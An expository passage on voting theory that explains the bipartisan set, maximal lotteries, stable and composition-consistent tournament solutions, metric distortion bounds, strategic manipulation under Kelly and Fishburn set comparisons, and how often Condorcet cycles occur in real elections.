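If there is a Condorcet winner, both parties should offer it. Otherwise every option loses to some other option, so a party whose choice is predictable will lose. A party can avoid this by choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a **mixed strategy**. The game is in **equilibrium** when neither party can raise its average score by changing its own strategy.

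In the five-option example, suppose one party offers *a*, *b* and *d* with probability 1/3 each. The table shows how each option scores against that party.

| Option | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *d* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| *b* | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| *c* | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1/3 |
| *d* | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| *e* | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |

No option averages more than zero against this mixture, so when both parties use it, neither can gain by switching and the game is in equilibrium. A party that offered *c* or *e* instead would lose a third of a point on average.

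Real parties seldom choose their platforms at random, but the probabilities can also describe how unsure each party is about the other's choice. If we draw one option from the equilibrium mixture and another from any other distribution, the first is at least as likely to beat the second as to lose to it. In this sense the mixture is a random counterpart of a Condorcet winner, which gives a group a better reason to care about it than the model of competing parties does.

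### Why there is only one equilibrium

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the game has an equilibrium. Since both parties have the same options and payoffs, neither can secure more than zero on average. An equilibrium strategy is therefore one against which no option averages more than zero.

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) and Fisher and Ryan (1995) independently proved that every tournament has exactly one such strategy, and that it uses an odd number of options. Those options form the **bipartisan set**, which contains *a*, *b* and *d* in the five-option example.

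Both facts follow from an argument about odd and even numbers. Let *P* and *Q* be equilibrium strategies, possibly the same one.

1. *Q* averages at most zero against *P*, and *P* at most zero against *Q*. One average is the negative of the other, so both are zero. Since no option averages more than zero against *P*, every option that *Q* uses must average exactly zero. The same holds with *P* and *Q* exchanged, and when they are the same strategy. So every option that either strategy uses averages zero against both.
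2. Scale *P*'s probabilities up to whole-number weights that are not all even. For any option *x* that *P* uses, the options that *x* beats have the same total weight as the options that beat *x*. The weights of all the options other than *x* therefore add up to an even number, so *x*'s weight is odd exactly when the total is odd. This holds for every option in use, and at least one weight is odd, so all the weights are odd and so is their total. Only an odd number of odd weights can have an odd total.
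3. Suppose *P* and *Q* were different. Scale the differences between their probabilities up to whole numbers that are not all even. By the reasoning in step 2, each difference is odd exactly when their total is odd. But the differences add up to zero, so they would all have to be even, which is a contradiction.

The scaling requires the probabilities to be ratios of whole numbers. We can assume this because the equilibrium conditions involve only whole numbers, so if there were several equilibria, at least two would have such probabilities.

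The bipartisan set therefore has at least three members when there is no Condorcet winner. In the 36-option tournament of Brandt and Grundbacher, it has nine, each with probability 1/9. Each of the nine beats four of the other eight and loses to four. Each of the remaining 27 options beats four of the nine and loses to five, so its average payoff against this lottery is −1/9.

### Excluding an option that no single rival covers

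The bipartisan set lies inside every covering set, including the minimal one. Let *C* be any covering set, and consider the equilibrium of the game played on *C* alone. For any alternative *o* outside *C*, some member *y* of *C* beats *o* and everything in *C* that *o* beats, so *y* does at least as well as *o* against every member of *C*. Since *y* averages at most zero against the equilibrium mixture, so does *o*. The mixture is therefore still an equilibrium on the full menu. The full menu has only one equilibrium, so the bipartisan set lies inside *C*.

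The bipartisan set and the minimal covering set differ in the six-option case from the previous section. Call the five options in the circle *v*₁ to *v*₅, where each beats the next two, and let the sixth option, *w*, beat only *v*₁ and *v*₃. The equilibrium lottery gives each of the five in the circle probability 1/5. Each of them beats two of the others and loses to two, so it averages zero against this lottery. Option *w* beats two and loses to three, so it averages −1/5 and is not in the bipartisan set. But none of the five covers *w*, so the minimal covering set contains all six.

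A supporter of *w* can fairly say that no single rival is better in every respect. An opponent can reply that *w* does worse than the others against the group as a whole, but this depends on how much weight each member of the group gets. Equal weights are easy to defend here because every member of the circle is in the same position. In a less regular tournament, the weights come from the equilibrium itself, so someone who rejects the game as a guide has less reason to accept them.

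*On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* uses a test due to Laslier, by which a new option enters the bipartisan set exactly when the options it beats had more than half of the probability before it arrived. Option *w* beats options with a total probability of 2/5, so it stays out. If it also beat *v*₄, the total would be 3/5 and *w* would enter. The equilibrium would then give 1/3 each to *v*₃ and *v*₅, 1/9 each to *v*₁, *v*₂ and *w*, and nothing to *v*₄.

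### How copies share a weight

These probabilities are uneven because *v*₁, *v*₂ and *w* are now effectively three versions of one option. All three beat *v*₃ and lose to *v*₅, and they form a cycle among themselves.

The same thing happens in a simpler setting. Suppose *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, so each has probability 1/3. Someone then replaces *z* with three similar versions that form a cycle among themselves. Each version beats *x* and loses to *y*. Options *x* and *y* keep 1/3 each, and the three versions get 1/9 each.

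Which version of *z* a party offers makes no difference against *x* or *y*, so only the versions' combined probability matters, and this stays at 1/3. The versions differ only in their results against one another, so they divide the 1/3 in the same proportions as if they were the only options in the game. If one version beat the other two, it would get the whole 1/3.

This property is called **composition-consistency**. The rule picks the best members of the best groups of similar options, so adding copies of an option does not change which of the other options it picks. Copeland's rule lacks this property, as the earlier example of a bill submitted twice showed.

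### Counting votes as well as wins

In a second version of the game, the winning party gains the **margin** instead of a single point. The margin is the number of voters who prefer its option minus the number who prefer its rival's. A **maximal lottery** is a probability distribution over options whose expected margin against any other distribution is never negative. Fishburn studied such lotteries in detail in 1984. Germain Kreweras had already considered the win-or-lose version in 1965, and some researchers also call its lotteries maximal. Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, distinguish C1 maximal lotteries, which use only wins and losses, from C2 maximal lotteries, which use margins.

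In the five-option example, every majority is two blocs to one, so both versions give the same probabilities. The probabilities differ if, among seven voters, three rank the options *abc*, two *bca* and two *cab*. Then *a* beats *b* by three votes, *b* beats *c* by three, and *c* beats *a* by one. The win-or-lose version gives each option 1/3. The margin version gives 3/7 to *a*, 1/7 to *b* and 3/7 to *c*. Each option breaks even on average against this mixture. For example, *a* wins by three votes against *b* and loses by one against *c*, but it is three times as likely to face *c*.

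The versions can also differ in which options they use. Suppose we add 51 pairs of voters to the 303 in the five-option example, with each pair built by McGarvey's recipe to favor *c* over *d* and cancel out on every other comparison. The tournament stays the same, so the bipartisan set is still *a*, *b* and *d*. But *c*'s lead over *d* rises from 101 votes to 203. Against an equal mixture of *a*, *b* and *d*, *c* now wins by 203 votes a third of the time and loses by 101 the rest of the time, so it comes out slightly ahead on average. The maximal lottery must therefore include *c*.

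With an odd number of voters, every margin is odd, so the proof above also shows that there is only one margin-based lottery and that it uses an odd number of options. With an even number of voters, there may be several lotteries in either version. Suppose one voter ranks three options *pqr* and another ranks them *rpq*. Both prefer *p* to *q*, and the other pairs tie. Any mixture of *p* and *r* is a maximal lottery, but no maximal lottery can include *q*, because *p* would beat that lottery on average. The **essential set** contains every option with positive probability in at least one maximal lottery, in this case *p* and *r*. When there are no ties and every win counts equally, it is the bipartisan set.

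### A high probability is not a sign of merit

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a higher probability does not mean a better record. In the example with seven voters, *c* has the worst record, with a one-vote win and a three-vote loss, yet it gets three times the probability of *b*, whose win and loss are both by three votes. Option *c* gets a large share because *a* beats *b* by three votes. Without enough weight on *c*, which beats *a*, a party could gain by offering *a*.

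The win-or-lose version has the same feature. In the six-option tournament, modified so that *w* beats *v*₄, *v*₂ beats three options, including *v*₃, which beats only two. But *v*₃ has three times the probability of *v*₂, because *v*₂ shares its weight with two near-copies.

A group shouldn't narrow the bipartisan set by keeping only its most probable members. The bipartisan set is monotonic, but Brandt and colleagues point out that the narrower rule would not be, so an option could lose its place by winning one more contest.

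### Merging two electorates

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, give an argument for the margin version that does not depend on the game. They combine composition-consistency with **population-consistency**, which requires that if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Otherwise, a planner could change the outcome by splitting up the voters.

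Maximal lotteries meet this condition because combining two electorates adds their margins. If a lottery never has a negative expected margin in either electorate, it cannot have one in the combined electorate.

Wins and losses do not add in this way. Suppose the seven voters above join five others, of whom two rank the options *acb*, two *bac* and one *cba*. Among the five, *a* beats *c* by three votes, *c* beats *b* by one, and *b* beats *a* by one. Each electorate has a three-way cycle, so the win-or-lose version gives every option 1/3 in both. Together, however, the twelve voters prefer *a* to each of the other options by seven votes to five, so the lottery must choose *a* with certainty. This happens because the two cycles run in opposite directions and their margins offset each other, but the win-or-lose version ignores margins. In the margin version, the two electorates choose different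 lotteries, so the condition does not apply when they merge.

Brandl and colleagues proved that the margin version is the only rule that satisfies both conditions along with some background requirements. For example, a small change in the electorate must not change the result abruptly, and the rule must almost always return a single lottery. No rule that returns a plain set of options can satisfy both conditions and the background requirements. Returning every option that is not Pareto-dominated satisfies both conditions, but almost never settles on one result.

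**Random dictatorship**, which chooses the favorite of a randomly drawn voter, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. It divides probability among similar options based only on the voters who rank one of them first, ignoring how other voters compare them.

The theorem also bears on an eighteenth-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is characteristic of scoring rules such as Borda's, which gives options points for their positions in each ranking. Condorcet objected that Borda's rule can reject an option that beats all the others. In 1978 Young and Levenglick showed that no rule returning plain sets can both satisfy population-consistency and always elect a Condorcet winner alone, but maximal lotteries do both.

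The original proof worked with fractions of the electorate instead of individual voters. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to electorates with a finite number of voters. They also found that the proof needs an unlimited supply of possible options. If only finitely many options could ever arise, other rules can satisfy both conditions, although their lotteries are still approximately maximal.

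The theorem shows that the win-or-lose version, which uses only wins and losses, gives up population-consistency but keeps composition-consistency. A single group choosing once may not mind, since it has no separate electorates to merge.

### How far can the lottery be from the best option?

If voters prefer options closer to them, every member of the bipartisan set has an average distance from voters at most five times the lowest possible, because every member is uncovered. Frank and Lederer show that the expected average distance under the win-or-lose lottery is at most four times the lowest. With no ties, this follows from results already given. Let *y* be the option with the lowest average distance. Options that beat *y* have at most three times its average distance, and other uncovered options have at most five times. Since the lottery at least breaks even against *y*, it gives at least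 as much probability to options that beat *y* as to options that *y* beats, so the expected ratio is at most four. Frank and Lederer also prove that no rule based only on wins and losses can guarantee a ratio below four for menus of every size.

In the earlier example with 1,001 voters, *x*, *y* and *z* form a cycle, and the voters' total distances to them are 2,502, 502 and 1,502. Choosing each with probability 1/3 gives an expected total of 1,502, about three times the minimum.

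*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proved that using margins lowers the bound to three. No rule that uses only the vote totals for each pair can do better. The example with 1,001 voters comes very close to this bound. Option *y* beats *x* by 999 votes, while each of the other two wins is by a single vote. The margin version therefore chooses *z* with probability 999/1,001 and *y*, the best option for the voters, with probability only 1/1,001. The expected total is again 1,502.

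Charikar and colleagues found that whenever the margin version does this badly, nearly half the voters must be very close to the best option. In the example, 500 of the 1,001 voters are exactly at *y*. Random dictatorship does much better in such cases. Here it would choose *y* about half the time and *z* nearly all the rest of the time, for an expected total of about twice the minimum. Charikar and colleagues therefore mix the maximal lottery with a rule that picks a random voter's favorite among the options that survive a version of covering based on large majorities. This lowers the bound to 2.753, but it requires more information than the vote totals for each pair.

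*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah 2026) lowers it further with a generalization of maximal lotteries. Under a maximal lottery, the probability that a random voter prefers any given rival to the option drawn is at most 1/2, counting a draw of the rival itself as half. Shah's lottery must pass a similar test in which the voter compares the rival with the best of *k* draws. The limit for *k* draws is 1/(*k* + 1), but *k* is random, and the lottery has to meet the average of these limits. The final decision still takes only one draw. No randomized rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains. The paper is a preprint. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, produced the proofs under Shah's guidance, and Shah reports having verified them.

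These bounds concern averages over the lottery, but a group that decides once gets only one draw. Every option the win-or-lose lottery might choose, meaning every member of the bipartisan set, is within five times the minimum. For the margin version, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves only that each possible choice is within about 8.12 times the minimum. The margin version therefore has a better guarantee on average but a weaker proven guarantee for the worst draw.

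The difference may matter little in ordinary elections. Frank and Lederer calculated the worst distance ratio consistent with the rankings in many simulated elections and in real ones. The averages were well below the theoretical limits and similar for all five randomized rules they tested, including random dictatorship and both kinds of maximal lottery.

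## How do the five sets relate, and what does each guarantee?

The bipartisan set always lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle. The Banks set also lies inside the uncovered set, but it doesn't always contain the minimal covering set or lie inside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, all five sets contain only that option.

| Set | Always lies inside | May share no option with | In the five-option example |
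|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | – | – | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| Uncovered set | top cycle | – | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Banks set | uncovered set, top cycle | bipartisan set | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Minimal covering set | uncovered set, top cycle | – | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| Bipartisan set | minimal covering set, uncovered set, top cycle | Banks set | *a*, *b*, *d* |

In the five-option example, the Banks set is the same as the uncovered set, and the bipartisan set is the same as the minimal covering set. The first two differ in the earlier seven-option tournament, and the last two differ in the earlier six-option one.

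The Banks set and the minimal covering set always share at least one option, as Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton showed in 1995. Let *M* be the minimal covering set, and take a chain of members of *M* that no other member of *M* can extend at the top. Suppose an outsider *o* could extend it. Some member *m* of *M* covers *o* when *o* is added to *M*, so *m* beats everything in *M* that *o* beats, including the whole chain. Then *m* could also extend the chain, which contradicts how we chose it. So no option can extend the chain at the top, and its top option belongs to both sets.

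Copeland's rule also chooses from the uncovered set, but all its choices may lie outside the Banks set. Moulin gave an example with thirteen options in 1986, and Hudry later proved that no smaller one exists.

### How the Banks and bipartisan sets can be disjoint

The Banks set and the bipartisan set do not always overlap. Brandt and Grundbacher settled this open question with their tournament of 36 options, nine of them in the bipartisan set and the other 27 in the Banks set.

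The nine form three groups of three. The members of each group form a cycle, and so do the groups, with every member of one group beating every member of the next. A chain drawn from the nine can use only two groups and only two members of each, so it has at most four members. There are 27 chains of that size, and for each one the tournament includes an option that beats those four members and loses to the other five. These 27 options are outside the bipartisan set because each loses to five of the nine. But any chain made up only of the nine can be extended by adding one of the 27 at its head.

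A longer chain that includes some of the 27 below the top does not work either. Any *x* among the nine beats 19 options. Three of the 27, the blockers, each beat *x* and all but four of those 19. The four exceptions are different for each blocker, and these three sets of four form a cycle, with every member of one set beating every member of the next. A chain contains no cycles, so it cannot include members of all three sets, and the blocker whose exceptions it leaves out beats the whole chain. In the seven-option example, the cycle of *e*, *f* and *g* kept *d* out of the Banks set in the same way.

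So none of the nine is in the Banks set. The other 27 are in equivalent positions, so a rule that doesn't depend on the options' names must choose all of them or none, and the Banks set contains them all. The minimal covering set contains the bipartisan set and shares an option with the Banks set, so it contains all 36.

A group therefore cannot defend choosing from the bipartisan set by claiming that strategic voters might have elected one of its members. The claim is safer with ten options or fewer, because the two sets then always overlap.

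### Gaining a win should not cost an option its place

All five sets are monotonic, meaning that a chosen option stays chosen when it gains wins and nothing else changes. This is easy to see for the uncovered set and the Banks set, because after an option gains a win, fewer options could cover it or go above it in a chain.

A rule that keeps only the most probable members of the bipartisan set is not monotonic, as the six-option tournament from the previous section shows. There the lottery gives each of the five options in the circle probability 1/5, so the rule keeps all five. If the result between *v*₁ and *v*₄ is reversed so that *v*₁ wins, then *v*₁, *v*₂ and *w* become near-copies and share a probability of 1/3, which gives them 1/9 each. *v*₃ and *v*₅ get 1/3 each, and *v*₄ gets nothing. The rule now drops *v*₁, even though its only change was an extra win, while the bipartisan set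 still contains it.

### Combining menus and removing rejected options

A rule is **stable** if it chooses a set from each of two menus exactly when it chooses that set from the two menus combined. Equivalently, removing rejected options must never change the choice set, and if two menus have the same choice set, their combination must have it too.

The uncovered set fails both requirements in the five-option example. We saw that it drops *c* once the rejected option *e* is removed, leaving *a*, *b* and *d*. It also chooses *a*, *b* and *d* from the menu of *a*, *b*, *d* and *e*. It therefore rejects *c* and *e* when each is offered without the other, but chooses *c* along with *a*, *b* and *d* when both are available. The Banks set gives the same results on all three menus.

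A rule can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose a rule returns the top cycle when that excludes exactly one option, and otherwise returns the whole menu. If *x* beats both *y* and *z*, the rule chooses only *x* from {*x*, *y*} and from {*x*, *z*}, but returns all three options from the combined menu. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* shows that removing a rejected option still never changes what rules of this kind choose.

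The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are stable because the test for each applies to outsiders one at a time, so the result for one outsider doesn't depend on which others are available. For the bipartisan set, the test is whether the outsider scores less than zero on average against the lottery.

*On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* proves that every stable rule is completely determined by the cases in which it rejects exactly one option. To defend such a rule, a group only has to justify those rejections.

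### Keeping only the best version

A composition-consistent rule picks the best members of the best groups of similar options, where similar options have the same results against every option outside their group.

The top cycle fails this condition in the four-option tournament where the bill is submitted twice. The drafts *x* and *y* form a group in a three-way cycle with *w* and *z*, so a composition-consistent rule must choose *w*, *z* and the better draft, *x*. The top cycle also includes *y*. This failure is milder than that of Copeland's rule, because the result between the drafts does not affect whether the top cycle includes *w*, *z* or at least one draft.

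The other four sets are composition-consistent when there are no ties. With ties, composition consistency depends on how the group extends the rule. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that one common version of the uncovered set lets a copy of an option affect the others when there are ties. A group that expects ties should check the version it plans to use.

| Set | Monotonic | Stable | Composition-consistent | Avoids Pareto-dominated options | Time to find the whole set |
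|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | yes | yes | only a weaker version | no | proportional to the number of pairwise results |
| Uncovered set | yes | no | yes | yes | about *m*^2.38 for *m* options |
| Banks set | yes | no | yes | yes | no fast method unless P = NP |
| Minimal covering set | yes | yes | yes | yes | a power of *m* |
| Bipartisan set | yes | yes | yes | yes | a power of *m* |

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set have every property in the table, and a computer can find both quickly.

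These times assume that the group already has every pairwise result. Collecting the results may take more work than the computation, and the choice of rule does little to reduce that work. Suksompong reports a theorem by Dey in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*: any reliable method of finding the top cycle, the uncovered set or the Banks set needs, in the worst case, a number of results proportional to the square of the number of options.

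Suppose ten options form two circles of five, and each option beats the next two in its own circle. Suppose also that the first circle has won every contest between the circles that the group has checked so far. If one such contest is still unchecked, the group can't know the top cycle, which is the first circle if that circle wins the contest and all ten options if it loses. The group must therefore check all 25 contests between the circles.

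### A limit on how selective a stable rule can be

Suppose we reverse all of one option's results, so that it beats the options it lost to and loses to those it beat. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* proves that a stable rule that rejected the option before the reversal must choose it afterward.

For the proof, suppose a stable rule rejects an option *o* both before and after the reversal. Take two copies, *X* and *Y*, of the tournament formed by the other options. Let *X*⁺ and *Y*⁺ contain the options that originally beat *o*, and let *X*⁻ and *Y*⁻ contain those that lost to it. Between the copies, let *X*⁺ beat *Y*⁻, *Y*⁻ beat *X*⁻, *X*⁻ beat *Y*⁺, and *Y*⁺ beat *X*⁺.

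1. If a single member of *Y* joins *X*, its results match those of *o*, either before or after the reversal. The rule therefore rejects it and chooses whatever it would choose from *X* alone.
2. This is true for every member of *Y*, so by stability the rule makes the same choice from *X* and *Y* combined. It chooses only members of *X*.
3. The same reasoning with the copies exchanged shows that it chooses only members of *Y*, which is a contradiction.

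Reversing *o*'s results pairs each tournament with another. A stable rule chooses *o* in at least one tournament of every pair, so it chooses *o* in at least half of all tournaments. Since this applies to every option, the rule chooses at least half the options on average.

The bipartisan set achieves this minimum. By Laslier's test from the previous section, an option belongs to the set if and only if the options it beats hold more than half the probability in the lottery without it. Reversing all of an option's results swaps the options it beats with those it loses to, so it belongs to the set in exactly one of the two tournaments, the original or the reversed one. With three options, for example, two of the eight possible tournaments are cycles, from which the rule chooses all three options. The other six have a Condorcet winner, which is the only option chosen. That makes twelve choices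 in eight tournaments, or 1.5 on average.

Therefore, no stable rule selects fewer alternatives on average than the bipartisan set. This average counts all possible patterns of wins equally, but real electorates produce some patterns much more often than others.

### The conditions that single out the bipartisan set

The bipartisan set is the only stable, monotonic and composition-consistent rule that is this selective and also **regular**, meaning that it chooses every option when all have the same number of wins. The proof starts with any rule *S* that has these properties and a tournament in which the bipartisan set leaves out exactly one option, *o*.

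1. The lottery's weights are odd whole numbers when scaled up. Replace each member of the bipartisan set with as many copies as its weight, arranged so that all of a member's copies have equally many wins against one another. All the copies of all the members then have the same number of wins among themselves, and *o* loses to more than half of them.
2. Give *o* extra wins until it loses to only one more copy than it beats. If *S* rejects *o* now, it must also have done so before, by monotonicity.
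3. Add an option *q* that beats everything that beats *o*, and loses both to *o* and to everything *o* beats. All options now have the same number of wins, so *S* must choose *q*.
4. Reverse all of *q*'s results. Because *S* is as selective as the bipartisan set, it chooses *q* in only one of these two tournaments, so it now rejects *q*.
5. Options *o* and *q* now have the same results against everything else, but *q* beats *o*. If *S* chose *o*, it would still choose *o* when *o* beat *q* instead. But *o* would then be in exactly the position from which *S* has just rejected *q*. So *S* rejects *o*, and by stability it still does when *q* leaves.

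Regularity then makes *S* choose all the copies, and composition-consistency carries the result back to the original tournament. So whenever the bipartisan set leaves out exactly one option, *S* rejects that option and no other. Because a stable rule is determined by the cases where it rejects exactly one option, *S* always chooses from within the bipartisan set. Both rules choose half the options on average, so they are the same.

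Monotonicity is essential here because a rule that reverses every result before finding the bipartisan set meets all the other conditions but picks the loser from every pair.

Regularity is the easiest condition to reject. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* concedes that it lacks the normative appeal of the others. Two options can have the same number of wins even though one has beaten much stronger rivals, and the earlier objections to Copeland's rule are a reason not to treat equal totals as equal merit. Still, rejecting regularity may not allow any other rule. On menus of up to seven options, a computer search found no other rule that is stable, monotonic and equally selective. This evidence is limited because small tournaments are often so symmetrical that they leave a rule few possible choices.

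Rejecting stability would matter more. Anyone who accepts the earlier argument that *e*'s win over *b* counts against *b* has a reason to keep *c* and no reason to want stability. Dropping stability also removes the limit on selectivity. Copeland's rule, for example, is more selective than the bipartisan set.

### When is one set better than another?

A voter **manipulates** a rule by reporting a false ranking and getting a result they prefer. In the 1970s Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a rule always names a single winner, and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes manipulate the rule. Tournament solutions return sets, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Whether a voter can manipulate them depends on how the voter compares sets.

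In **Kelly's** comparison, a different set is better if every member of it is at least as good as every member of the old set. This suits voters who know nothing about how the group will pick the final option from the set. In **Fishburn's** comparison, a different set is better if every option that enters is better than everything in the old set and every option that leaves is worse than everything in the new one. This suits voters who expect a chairperson to pick his or her favorite from the set but don't know the chairperson's ranking. The table applies the comparisons to a voter who ranks three options *abc*.

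| Old set | New set | Kelly | Fishburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | *a*, *b* | better | better |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* | not comparable | better |
| *a*, *c* | *b* | not comparable | not comparable |

Every improvement in Kelly's sense is also one in Fishburn's, so a rule that resists Fishburn manipulation also resists Kelly manipulation.

Copeland's rule fails even Kelly's weaker test. Suppose each bloc in the five-option example is a single voter, so the rankings are *abcde*, *cdaeb* and *ebdac*. Copeland's rule picks *a*. The second voter prefers *d* to *a* and can report *dceab* instead. Then *d* beats *c*, and *e* beats *a*. Option *d* now has three wins and no other option has more than two, so the rule picks *d*.

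The same lie changes the bipartisan set from *a*, *b* and *d* to *b*, *d* and *e*. The second voter has replaced *a* with *e*, which that voter likes less.

### Why monotonic, stable rules resist Kelly manipulation

*Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt 2010) proves that no voter can manipulate a monotonic and stable rule in Kelly's sense. Suppose a voter moves a rejected option down. By monotonicity, the rule must still reject it, since otherwise moving it back up would make the rule reject an option it had chosen. By stability, removing the option doesn't change the choice set either before or after the move. The remaining options have the same pairwise results in both cases, so the move never changes the choice set.

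Suppose that a voter's honest ranking leads to the set *X*, and a lie leads to a different set *Y* that is better in Kelly's sense. Let *m* be the member of *Y* that the voter honestly likes least. Then no member of *X* is better than *m* in the honest ranking. Consider a third ranking that puts *m* and everything honestly above it at the top, in the order the lie gives them, and everything else below, in honest order.

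- To get from the honest ranking to this one, the voter reorders only *m* and the options above it. None of these except possibly *m* is in *X*, and *m* starts at the bottom of them, so it can only rise. The voter has moved only rejected options down, and the result is still *X*.
- To get there from the lie, the voter moves down only options that are honestly below *m*. None of them is in *Y*, so the result is still *Y*.

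The same ranking would have to produce two different sets, which is impossible.

This covers the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. The uncovered set is not stable, but it resists Kelly manipulation because it always contains the bipartisan set. If a lie improved the uncovered set in Kelly's sense, every member of the new set would be at least as good as every member of the old one, and the same would be true of the bipartisan sets inside them. The bipartisan set can't improve this way, so it would stay the same. Two sets related this way share at most one option, so the bipartisan set would contain only that option, which would be a Condorcet winner before and after the lie. The uncovered set would then contain only that option in both cases, so the lie would not have changed it.

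The Banks set may have no alternatives in common with the bipartisan set, so this argument does not cover it. In 2023 Brandt and Grundbacher listed the question of whether the Banks set resists Kelly manipulation as an open problem, and nobody appears to have settled it since.

The positive results also require voters to rank all options strictly. According to *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021), only very indecisive rules can resist Kelly manipulation once voters may be indifferent between options.

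### Why only the top cycle resists Fishburn manipulation

With the same three voters, the third can manipulate the uncovered set in Fishburn's sense. That voter's honest ranking is *ebdac*, and the uncovered set is *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the voter reports *bedac* instead, *b* beats *e* and then covers *c*, so the uncovered set shrinks to *a*, *b* and *d*. This removes *c*, the voter's least favorite option. The voter loses nothing by ranking their favorite, *e*, second, because *e* was already excluded. The same false ranking also manipulates the Banks set.

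The top cycle is immune. Suppose a lie changes it from *X* to *Y*, and the voter prefers *Y* in Fishburn's sense.

1. Suppose *Y* only drops options from *X*. After the lie, every member of *Y* beats every dropped option. The voter honestly prefers the members of *Y* to those options, so telling the truth can only increase these majorities. With honest votes, then, *Y* beats everything outside it, including the options outside *X*. But *X* was the smallest set with this property.
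2. Suppose *Y* adds options to *X*, whether or not it also drops some. With honest votes, every member of *X* beats the added options. The voter honestly prefers the added options to *X*, so lying can't give them any more support, and *X* still beats them. If *X* and *Y* have members in common, those members beat everything outside *Y* as well as the added options, so *Y* was not the smallest set with this property. If they have none in common, *Y* would have to beat *X* after the lie, which is impossible because *X* still beats *Y*.

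Brandt and Lederer prove a converse for every rule based on margins, including those that use only wins and losses. Such a rule must always return a dominant set if it resists Fishburn manipulation, treats options alike, can make any option the sole winner, and gives the same result when every voter is duplicated. The top cycle is the smallest dominant set, so no rule that meets these conditions can be more selective. It is also the only one of these rules that can return every possible set of options. For tournaments without ties, the requirement to return a dominant set applies when there are at least five options. With four or fewer, the uncovered set also resists manipulation.

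This explains Brandt and Geist's earlier, computer-aided result that no tournament solution can both resist Fishburn manipulation and always avoid Pareto-dominated options, meaning options that every voter ranks below the same alternative. A rule that resists manipulation must keep the whole top cycle, which sometimes contains such an option. The uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set never contain one, so voters can manipulate all four.

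The theorem covers rules that use margins, so knowing the size of each majority doesn't help, but using full rankings does. If a group first removes every Pareto-dominated option and then finds the top cycle of the rest, a procedure Bordes considered, the result resists Fishburn manipulation. Voters can manipulate the result if the group performs the two steps in the opposite order.

Even the plain top cycle guarantees that no other set is better for every voter, at least when voters compare sets in Fishburn's way. In the four-option example with rankings *xwyz*, *zxwy* and *yzxw*, the top cycle includes *w* even though everyone prefers *x* to *w*. But dropping *w* would not be better for the first voter, who prefers *w* to *y* and *z*.

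All of these guarantees depend on voters not knowing how the group will pick from the final set. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) studies the case where voters know the tie-breaking order, and measures a manipulation by the number of honest votes it is worth. The paper shows that under nontrivial rules that use only wins and losses and treat options alike, a lie can be worth at least *n* − 2 votes in an electorate of *n*. A group that wants protection from manipulation must therefore choose a suitable set and also keep its final step unpredictable.

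## How often do cycles occur, and how far do the sets narrow the choice?

In elections with ranked ballots, one candidate nearly always beats every other head to head. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for such candidates, called Condorcet winners, in three collections of elections and in polls from a free website where any group can rank a list of options.

| Collection | Contests | Average number of options | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner |
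|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.

Of the 1,936 elections, 16 (less than 1%) had no Condorcet winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports 13 such cases among 1,171 elections, though many of these may also be among the 1,936. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, found nine tournaments without a Condorcet winner among 354 in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In those nine, the uncovered set had at most four members, even though one of the tournaments had 242 options.

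The online polls are the most similar to committee votes because the groups are small. More than a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner, but that figure includes polls where the leading options tied, so cycles are less common. Small groups often produce ties. If 32 people each toss a coin to decide between two options, the options tie about 14% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for 70,000 people.

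### What real cycles look like

In a 2022 election for the Oakland school board, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had taken the opposite view, Hutchinson would have been a Condorcet winner.

The cycle in a 2021 Minneapolis council election was even more fragile. Worlobah beat Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Eight voters could have made Arab the Condorcet winner by ranking Arab above Worlobah instead of below. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) adds that the cycle might have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five candidates.

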